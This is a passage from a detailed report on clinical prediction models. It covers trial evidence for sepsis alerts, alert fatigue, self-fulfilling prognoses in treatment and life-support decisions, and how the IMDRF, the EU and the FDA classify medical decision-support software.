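| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Deaths in hospital | 25 of 313 (8.0%) | 13 of 285 (4.6%) | 0.086 |
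| Deaths within 28 days | 31 of 313 (9.9%) | 17 of 285 (6.0%) | 0.077 |

The median time from an antibiotic order to the first dose fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. The doctor had already decided to treat by the time of the order, so the pharmacist is a more likely cause of this part of the time saved than the model. The trial had no group with only the alert or only the pharmacist, so how much each contributed is unknown.

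The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, and faster antibiotics may not explain the extra days out of hospital. Time to antibiotics had a correlation of only −0.18 with days out of hospital, so it accounted for about 3 percent of the variation. But both groups received antibiotics at about the same rate, so the alert does not seem to have led to much unnecessary treatment.

The first version of the model was not obviously bad at MetroHealth, so the trial there doesn't show that a bad model can work well with a good team. Before the trial, the hospital ran the model silently for nine months. Among emergency patients with suspected infection, it flagged 89.5 percent of those who later died or spent three days in intensive care. Compared with the test the model failed in 2021, this one used a more severe outcome and a narrower group of patients, and it was closer to how the hospital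 planned to use the alert. The alert came before antibiotics only about half the time, but that was still often enough for it to be useful.

In *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), Scott and colleagues found no such benefit in children. In their stepped-wedge trial, four paediatric emergency departments started showing staff the alerts at different times. The models predicted septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Among 1,331 children with suspected sepsis, 39.0 percent received antibiotics and fluids within an hour of suspicion when the alerts were visible, compared with 38.9 percent when they were not. Staff liked the system, found it unobtrusive and were still using it six months later.

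That treatment measure could have missed a real benefit. It counted time from when staff suspected sepsis, so it would not change if an alert brought both suspicion and treatment forward by half an hour. Septic shock is a better test, and it was no less common with the alerts. But that result was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about half to almost two and a half times the odds of shock without alerts.

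An accurate model also saves little time if staff already act quickly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a Thai emergency department that compared a machine-learning alert with a conventional rule-based one. The model's AUROC was 0.93, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The share of patients treated within an hour rose from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, which is worthwhile but small given how much more accurate the model was. Patients at MetroHealth had been waiting three hours, so there was more room for an alert to reduce delays.

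Even when an alert fires before staff act, treatment may not be faster. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* reports on 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. A customised Epic alert fired before the first antibiotic order for 78 percent of them, yet it did not shorten the time to that order. The study was not randomised, so the patients with early alerts may have been harder to diagnose.

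### Do alerts prevent deaths?

Kim and colleagues combined 18 studies that reported deaths and found that mortality was 19 percent lower with sepsis alerts. However, the MetroHealth trial was the only randomised study in their review. Most of the others compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, which can show a fall in mortality even if the alerts save nobody. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients and 20 die. With the alert, doctors also diagnose 50 patients with milder sepsis, 2 of whom die, as they would have without it. Mortality among diagnosed patients falls from 20 to about 15 percent, although the same number of people die.

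The best-known mortality figures for machine-learning alerts also come from non-randomised studies. In a study of a system called TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Taj and colleagues judge the study's risk of bias to be serious, and prompt confirmation may have been more common when the diagnosis was clear or the ward was well staffed. In a before-and-after study of another system, COMPOSER, mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, but patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse who received the alert indicated that they would notify a doctor immediately.

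A small randomised trial found a far larger effect. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower among intensive-care patients when a machine-learning model triggered a phone call to the nurse in charge. The trial had only 142 patients, so the difference amounts to about nine deaths. I would not put much weight on this result, because different outcomes in so few patients could reverse it.

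The most convincing evidence comes from SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial in five Saudi hospitals. It used qSOFA, a score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Two abnormal findings triggered an alert. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that screening significantly reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days. The trial counted deaths among all ward patients, whether or not they were diagnosed with sepsis, so diagnosing more mild cases could not have produced the result.

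qSOFA is a poor predictor by the usual measures. Tarabichi quotes data from another hospital in which its sensitivity for death or a long stay in intensive care was 53.6 percent, compared with 89.5 percent for Epic's first model at MetroHealth. But the Saudi hospitals sent the alert to both the patient's nurse and physician and expected them to acknowledge it, and ward staff received training in how to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The comparison wards ran the same calculation but hid the alert, according to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*.

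SCREEN therefore supports the idea that a crude prediction can save lives if people reliably act on it. However, wards switched to the alert over time and never switched back, so the result depends on correctly adjusting for other changes between 2019 and 2021, including the Covid pandemic. The training may also have improved care for patients who never triggered an alert, in which case less of the benefit came from the score.

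### Alert fatigue

Staff who see many false alarms start to ignore alerts, including the correct ones. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a trial at a large academic health system in which an alert offered staff a short lesson on sepsis care. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but staff opened the lesson 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization* reports a survey of trainee doctors in Pennsylvania. Of those who recognised their hospital's sepsis alert, 62.5 percent complained of alert fatigue. Only 14 percent of the trainees replied, and those annoyed by the alerts may have been more likely to reply.

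Fatigue can make a more sensitive alert less useful. In a hypothetical hospital with 100 sepsis cases a month, an alert with a low threshold catches 80 cases but is right only 4 percent of the time, so staff receive 2,000 alerts. At a higher threshold, it catches 60 cases and is right 20 percent of the time, so they receive 300. If staff respond promptly to 90 percent of alerts in both situations, the low threshold helps 72 patients and the high one helps 54. If 2,000 alerts tire staff so much that they respond to only 30 percent, the low threshold helps 24.

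This is probably the main way version 2's greater accuracy could benefit patients. It roughly halves the number of false alarms for the same number of cases caught, so staff have more reason to take each alert seriously. The burden on staff also depends on how many alerts they receive and whether the alerts interrupt their work. About 80 percent of COMPOSER's alerts were wrong, yet each nurse received fewer than two a month. The MetroHealth team used a flag on the tracking board that did not interrupt anyone's work, and limited it to the emergency department, where they expected fewer than 12 alerts a day.

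Avoiding alert fatigue is not enough to speed up treatment. The alerts in Scott and colleagues' trial were infrequent and staff found them valuable, but treatment was no faster. Persistent prompting can change what staff do, though not always for the right patients. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports that paging clinicians increased guideline-recommended care, but many of the patients turned out to have negative cultures, and doctors often stopped their antibiotics early.

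Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit of sepsis alerts seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and how they respond as on the model's accuracy. This is plausible, but none of the trials they reviewed varied the model and the response separately. Researchers have begun to vary the response. A Columbia University trial with 25,668 participants, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, used the same simple criteria to trigger alerts to nurses and to prescribing clinicians.

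A trial could also vary the model while keeping the workflow the same. When the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study switched to version 2, they changed nothing else about their alerts and kept calculating the old scores in the background. A hospital with that set-up could randomly choose which version triggers each patient's alerts, then compare how soon patients get antibiotics and how many die.

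## Prognosis: accurate predictions that bring about harm

A prognosis is a prediction of how a patient's illness will turn out. A sepsis alert is meant to speed up treatment, but a poor prognosis sometimes leads doctors to withhold treatment because it is scarce or burdensome or seems futile. If the treatment would have helped, the patient does worse without it, and the poor prognosis looks correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that a model used to guide treatment can harm patients and still look as accurate as before, or more so.

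### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

In one example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients but wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will survive six months, then gives the therapy only to those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

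Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. If it gives everyone radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive. Without radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow tumours would still survive, but only 20 of those with fast tumours would.

The AUC is the share of all pairs of one survivor and one patient who died that the model ranks correctly, counting each tie as half. Under the old policy, 100 patients survive and 100 die, which makes 10,000 pairs. The survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one in 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs, and both had the same kind in 60 × 40 + 40 × 60 = 4,800.

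$$\text{AUC}_{\text{before}}=\frac{3600+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4800}{10000}=0.60$$

Under the new policy there are 80 survivors and 120 deaths, which make 9,600 pairs. The model is right in 60 × 80 = 4,800 of them and tied in 60 × 40 + 20 × 80 = 4,000.

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{after}}=\frac{4800+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4000}{9600}\approx 0.71$$

The AUC rises because the 20 extra deaths are all among patients who already had the worse prediction. The centre could have spared just as many people the side effects by withholding radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours.

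| Policy | Slow-tumour survivors | Fast-tumour survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Treat only fast tumours | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

A manager who used the AUC to choose between the two restricted policies would pick the one with 20 more deaths.

### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. If *Y* = 1 is a good outcome, *X* is a feature of the patient, and the subscripts 0 and *f* stand for the old policy and the one based on the model, the two conditions are

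$$p_f(Y=1\mid X=x)<p_0(Y=1\mid X=x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{AUC}_f\ge \text{AUC}_0$$

The proof covers a simple setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome, and a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so one of the two groups is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients stays the same.

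The new policy therefore changes treatment for exactly one group. The AUC rises if this change widens the gap in outcomes between the groups and falls if it narrows the gap. The gap can widen because the better-off group improved, which is a benefit, or because the worse-off group declined, which is a harm.

| What the model predicts, and who gets treated | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
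|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome; treat those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| A bad outcome; treat those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome; treat those with the best prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome; treat those with the best prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the last row. Most real hospitals fit none of the rows because they were already treating some patients and not others, a case van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to later work. But the simple setting is enough to refute the general rule that a high AUC after deployment shows a model is safe. A high AUC before deployment doesn't show this either, since the conditions for harm don't depend on it.

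The result holds without extreme assumptions about the treatment. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and harm also occurred when the treatment worked about equally well for both groups. The simulations can't show how often this happens in practice.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful model can also appear inaccurate once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model sorts 200 people into two groups of 100. Without treatment, 30 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would have a heart attack. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that prevents 18 of the 30 heart attacks. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53, and its predicted risk of 30 percent for the high-risk group now looks far too high, because only 12 percent had a heart attack. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such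 a model "beneficial self-defeating".

A hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw this model. Retraining it could be just as bad. A model trained on the new records would put the high-risk group at 12 percent, barely above the others, and if doctors then stopped the drug, the 18 heart attacks it had been preventing would occur. The public can make the same mistake. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change outcomes, notes that people may trust a model less after a predicted event fails to happen.

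Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain results such as the poor accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model in the 2021 validation. It probably explains little of that result, because the model's alerts tended to come too late to prevent much.

### Why unchanged calibration means unchanged outcomes

Checking calibration would have exposed the problem at the radiotherapy centre, because the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast tumours would survive and only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed any group's outcomes.

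The reasoning is short. If the model is calibrated on the old records, its prediction for each group equals that group's outcome under the old policy. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals the outcome under the new policy, so the two outcomes are equal. With π for the probability of treatment under each policy, the difference between them is

$$p_f(Y=1\mid x)-p_0(Y=1\mid x)=\big(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\big(p(Y_1=1\mid x)-p(Y_0=1\mid x)\big)$$

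This is zero only if the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on that group.

Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, although Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude otherwise. If the centre treated only fast tumours, the model would stay perfectly calibrated and nobody's survival would change, but 100 patients would avoid side effects. The theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. It also relies on the model having just two groups. A real model gives the same score to many different patients, so harm to some and benefit to others could cancel out and leave the calibration intact.

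Calibration is also a poor long-term safeguard, because developers often respond to a drop in accuracy by updating the model. If the centre retrained its model on records from the new policy, the model would predict survival of 60 and 20 percent and be perfectly calibrated. The centre would keep withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, and no later calibration check would reveal the harm. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which clinicians have access to it and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups.

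### Life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors have long worried about self-fulfilling prognoses after cardiac arrest. Many patients whose hearts restart remain in a coma because their brains went without oxygen. Doctors check their reflexes, record the brain's electrical activity and measure signs of nerve damage in the blood. If the results are bad, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up.

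Suppose 100 patients have a bad test result, and 10 of them would recover with continued support. If doctors withdraw support from 90 of the 100 without knowing which 10 would recover, about 9 of those 10 die. The records then show about one recovery, so the test appears to be right about 99 percent of the time when the true figure is 90 percent.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many patients lose a chance of recovery. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. Another 564 died of organ failure or a further arrest, and doctors may have limited some of their treatment. For each of these 1,431 patients, three or four experts from an international group of 38 independently estimated the chance that the patient would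 have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent or more | 63.8% of patients | 15.9% |
| 5 percent or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 percent or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The study's main figure, 63.8 percent, depends on the most optimistic expert in each group, so it would tend to rise with more experts. The figures for unanimous experts are more cautious, though they could still be too low. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had learned to judge such cases without seeing what happens when support continues. They recognised 30 disguised cases of patients who had recovered, but this test was easy because they saw information up to each patient's discharge.

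Withdrawing treatment from a patient who might recover isn't necessarily wrong. Elmer and colleagues point out that a family can reasonably decline further treatment because of the quality of life the patient could expect. But the family needs a reliable estimate to make that choice, and the usual accuracy measures can't show whether a model provides one.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these expert estimates to test prediction models. One neural network was trained only on patients whose outcome was known, and another also learned from the experts' estimates for the rest. The two networks had nearly the same AUC among patients with known outcomes (0.882 and 0.884). For patients with unknown outcomes, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' average estimate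 by 41 percentage points and were typically much higher, while the second network's differed by only 5 points.

Neither network is clearly safe to use. The first was trained on a group in which 68 percent of patients recovered, so it is probably too optimistic about patients whom doctors considered hopeless. The second's predictions match the experts' partly because it gives nearly everyone a low chance of recovery. Among patients with known outcomes, its average squared error was 0.407, whereas predicting 50 percent for every patient would give 0.25. A hospital comparing AUCs would see almost no difference between the two networks, even though they could give a family very different odds.

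### How reliable is a poor prognosis?

Patients who stay on life support provide better evidence about the tests. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions after severe brain injury, mentions cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients recovered well. Such cases prove that a prognosis can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

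*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and stayed on life support for at least four weeks. A year later, about two thirds had died or were severely disabled, including all 16 who had two or more bad test results at the two-week assessment. Studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors did not withdraw life support, also found no false predictions of a poor outcome when two recommended tests agreed.

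This is substantial evidence against the fear that poor prognoses come true mainly because doctors act on them. But with only 16 patients, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. Doctors who expect a bad outcome may also treat patients less intensively in other ways, even while continuing life support.

Goetze and colleagues also compared their patients with 39 others whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. The 39 patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued care. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors were not giving up on patients who could have recovered. But the doctors had seen the results and may have withdrawn support because of them. In that case, the group's results would look about as bad even if some of its patients could have recovered.

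Early tests more often give falsely bad results. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first reflex test instead of the latest one, the share of recovering patients with a falsely bad result rose from 3 to 18 percent. For brain recordings, the share rose from 0 to 10 percent. One patient had two bad results in the first week and none in the second, and later recovered. *The neurological phoenix* reports that European guidelines from 2025 address this danger by telling doctors to wait at least 72 hours, to require two tests that agree, and to keep observing patients whose prognosis remains unclear. Many patients will be in that unclear group, since fewer than a quarter of those who did badly in the German study had two bad results.

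### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) argue that a model meant to guide treatment should estimate the patient's risk under each option, which they call prediction under interventions. At the radiotherapy centre, doctors would see that patients with slow-growing tumours have a 60 percent chance of survival with or without treatment, while those with fast-growing tumours have a 40 percent chance with treatment and a 20 percent chance without it. These estimates would stay correct if the centre changed which patients it treated, so staff could check them after deployment without mistaking a change in policy for an error in the model.

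An ordinary model instead predicts the risk under current care, which mixes the options together:

$$E[Y\mid X]=P(T{=}1\mid X)\,E[Y\mid X,T{=}1]+P(T{=}0\mid X)\,E[Y\mid X,T{=}0]$$

Here *T* = 1 means the patient received the treatment. If the centre had treated a random half of the patients with fast tumours, the model would predict 30 percent survival for all of them, which is wrong whether or not a patient is treated.

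The best-known example of this danger is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. Sending them home would have taken that care away. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder version of the problem. Its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during the study, so a low score does not necessarily mean a low risk without statins.

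A model that includes treatment as an input can still mislead doctors about the effect of changing that treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues tested this with PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 15 percent. If a doctor changes the medication entry to "no", the prediction drops to 11 percent, but stopping the medication would not make her safer. The prediction drops because people who take the medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not an input to the model.

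Training a model only on untreated people has the same flaw, because untreated people tend to be healthier. Training it only on treated people is also a problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had received this treatment, yet 11 were meant to help doctors decide whether to start it.

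A randomised trial avoids these problems, but trials are often small, exclude many kinds of patients, and become harder to analyse when participants stop taking a long-term treatment. Developers who use ordinary records need to know when each patient started and stopped treatment, and everything that influenced both that decision and the outcome. They must also start follow-up at the treatment decision. Even then, they rely on the same untestable assumption about unrecorded influences as the counterfactual model for Allegheny County.

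Sometimes a single estimate is enough to decide about treatment. If a patient's risk without treatment is low, the doctor may not need to know how much treatment would lower it. If the outlook is poor even with treatment, that may be reason enough to stop treating.

When deciding whether to withdraw life support after cardiac arrest, doctors need to know the patient's chance of recovery if support continues. This is hardest to estimate for the kinds of patients from whom doctors almost always withdraw support, because local records contain hardly any similar patients whose support continued, and no statistical adjustment can supply the missing cases. Developers could use data from places where doctors do not routinely withdraw support. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* does this with patients from South Korea. A hospital elsewhere would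 still have to assume that, if support continued, its own patients would recover as often as Korean patients with the same test results.

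## Medical software rules that grade a prediction by its use

Regulators usually assign medical software a risk class based on how people will use its output, and the class determines how much evidence of accuracy the maker must supply. The best-known scheme is a 2014 grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The United States exempts some software from device regulation if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

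### The regulators' grid

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software by the patient's condition and how the output affects care. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. It is serious if treatment is not normally urgent but errors could lead to unnecessary procedures or long-term harm. It is non-serious if it needs only minor treatment.

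Software informs care if its output will not trigger any action soon. It drives care if the output guides the next test or treatment, for example by predicting a risk or detecting early signs of disease. At the highest level of use, it treats or diagnoses, and action follows immediately or soon afterwards. Category IV software has the greatest impact on patients.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
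|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The same sepsis model, with the same AUC, can fall into different categories depending on how its maker intends it to be used. Suppose it estimates a 30 percent chance that a hospital patient has sepsis. If the maker intends the figure as background in a summary of the patient's records, the software belongs in category II. If the figure is meant to prompt a nurse to order blood tests, the software belongs in category III. If staff are meant to treat the figure as a diagnosis and start antibiotics at once, the software belongs in category IV.

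The grid accounts for how directly an output leads to action and how much harm a wrong action could do, but not for how often the output is wrong. IMDRF lists users' ability to detect errors among the things that affect safety, but does not count it as a separate factor when it assigns a category. Its one adjustment for users is to treat a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without a specialist's support.

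The line between informing care and driving care is hard to draw, even for the regulators who defined it. They classify a migraine risk score for healthy people as driving care, but their explanation says the output will not trigger any action soon, which is their definition of informing. The mistake does no harm here because either classification puts the score in category I, but for a critical condition it would put the software in the wrong category.

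### Europe's Rule 11

The IMDRF grid is not binding, but the EU has a binding counterpart in Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, which puts software in class I, IIa, IIb or III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body is classified by separate criteria, and all other software is in class I. Makers can certify most class I software themselves, but the higher classes need approval from an independent body.

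Read literally, Rule 11 does not distinguish between informing and driving care, because a doctor who only considers a wrong estimate could still make a fatal decision. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group restores the distinction by linking the rule to the IMDRF grid. Category IV software goes into class III, category III into class IIb, and categories I and II into class IIa, so the three uses of the sepsis estimate would fall into three different European classes. Even the migraine score, which is in the grid's lowest category, would need independent approval. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising Rule 11 as part of a wider reform of the regulation.

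### The American exemption

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, takes some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
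2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose and inputs, describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and showing the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. FDA does not expect anyone to review a recommendation properly when a decision is urgent, because people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

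The paired examples below differ in urgency. In the industry webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the software on the right fails the fourth condition.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours |
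| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital, to guide immediate escalation of care |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

Faruq and Deoras also list software that alerts clinicians to sepsis or stroke as a device.

The American test also depends on the type of data the software analyses. Software that recommends an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history can escape enforcement, but not if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. The recommendation and the doctor's response might be identical in both cases. One justification is that a doctor can weigh a list of symptoms but can't read a spectrum unaided, so the type of input is a rough guide to whether the doctor can independently review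 the recommendation.

The fourth condition suits some outputs better than others. If software matches a patient to a treatment guideline, the doctor can read the guideline and see whether it applies. If a statistical model estimates a 12 percent risk of a heart attack, the doctor can check the inputs and read the validation study, but cannot work out whether 12 percent is right for this patient, so reviewing the basis of the prediction mostly means deciding whether to trust the model in general.

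### What changed in January 2026

FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The 2022 version exempted software only if it offered a list of options. Critics said this requirement forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" even where guidelines pointed to a single best treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The 2022 version also treated a risk score for a specific disease as too specific to be exempt.

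FDA still holds that a single specific output fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA no longer intends to enforce the rules. Such software is still legally a device, so FDA could change this policy without new legislation. FDA also moved its objection to urgent uses from the third condition to the fourth. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

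The new policy makes sense for treatment recommendations, because adding inferior drugs to a list does not help anyone. But doctors often have to judge for themselves whether only one option is appropriate, and FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The policy fits predictions less well. FDA's first example of software with only one appropriate recommendation is the cardiovascular risk score, which makes no recommendation. A 12 percent risk could lead a doctor to prescribe statins, advise a change of diet or do nothing, and the policy does not require the software's maker to show which usually happens.

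### Do clinicians catch wrong recommendations?

The exemption depends on clinicians being able to review recommendations, but patients are protected only if clinicians do so and notice the errors. Suppose software gives a wrong recommendation for 50 of 1,000 patients. If clinicians catch 40 of the errors, 10 patients get the wrong care, but if they catch only 10, 40 patients do. The software could meet the fourth condition in either case. FDA says developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum for how many errors users should catch. It cites only one source on automation bias, a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference.

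Experiments in medicine suggest that clinicians miss many AI errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73 percent correctly. A standard model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, which should have helped them spot the bias. Their accuracy with the biased model still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between 9 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

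Experience makes radiologists less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but not enough to prevent many errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

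Both experiments used images, which the American exemption excludes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) is a closer match. Lyell and colleagues had medical students prescribe drugs in simulated cases with the help of safety alerts, and FDA's examples of exempt software include such drug-interaction warnings. When the alerts were wrong or missing, the students made more errors than they did without software, although they could look up the drugs themselves. Qualified doctors would probably do better, but they have less time per prescription than students in an experiment.

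Allegheny County's call screeners, who could check the family's records themselves, seem to have noticed some wrong scores. The fourth condition is meant to make such checking possible. A software maker could test whether clinicians can catch errors by inserting some wrong recommendations in a simulation and counting how many they reject. This would be much better evidence than a description of the algorithm on a label.

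### When real use differs from stated use

A risk class based on use depends on the maker describing that use correctly. IMDRF defines intended use as the manufacturer's objective intent, as reflected in its specifications, instructions and other information. Like the grid, the EU AI Act's treatment of credit scoring relies on the maker's intended use, whereas the CJEU's test depends on whether the buyer, a bank, "draws strongly" on the score.

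Two hospitals could buy the same software for predicting kidney failure, which its maker describes as background information. Doctors at the first might glance at the score during weekly reviews, while the second might set a high score to trigger an automatic referral. The software has the same category at both hospitals, even though it drives care at the second. Connecting it to other software does not necessarily change its category either, because under the IMDRF scheme a program keeps its own category even as a module in a larger system.

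It makes practical sense for a regulator to start from the maker's description, because it has to decide what evidence to demand before anyone has used the product. It is harder to justify keeping the class based on that description once the product is on sale, when records could show how often a score leads to a test or treatment. In the United States, a maker's knowledge that doctors use a device for another purpose is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use. A company can therefore know that customers act on its "background" score and still keep the lower class, provided it does not promote or design the software for that purpose.

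### Software that drifts from informing to directing

A chatbot's role can change within one conversation. A patient may start by asking what causes chest pain and end up with advice about whether to go to hospital. FDA discussed this problem in its 18 August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The discussion paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

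It proposes a grid much like the IMDRF one. One axis is the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four steps on the other axis: information that does not direct action, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A risk score for a future cardiovascular event is on the first step, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is on the second.

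FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer would not lower the rating, and that FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole. Tools for patients could get a higher rating for potential harm, because patients can't check the output.

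Makers would have to test the finished product, not just the underlying model. But several of the proposed tests leave out what users do. In a shadow deployment, for example, the software runs on real cases but staff don't see its output, so the test measures only the prediction. A prospective study could measure users' response and the outcome, but FDA says it might not require one in every case. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this approach. The monitoring options it lists are repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. None of these would necessarily show whether a patient followed the advice.

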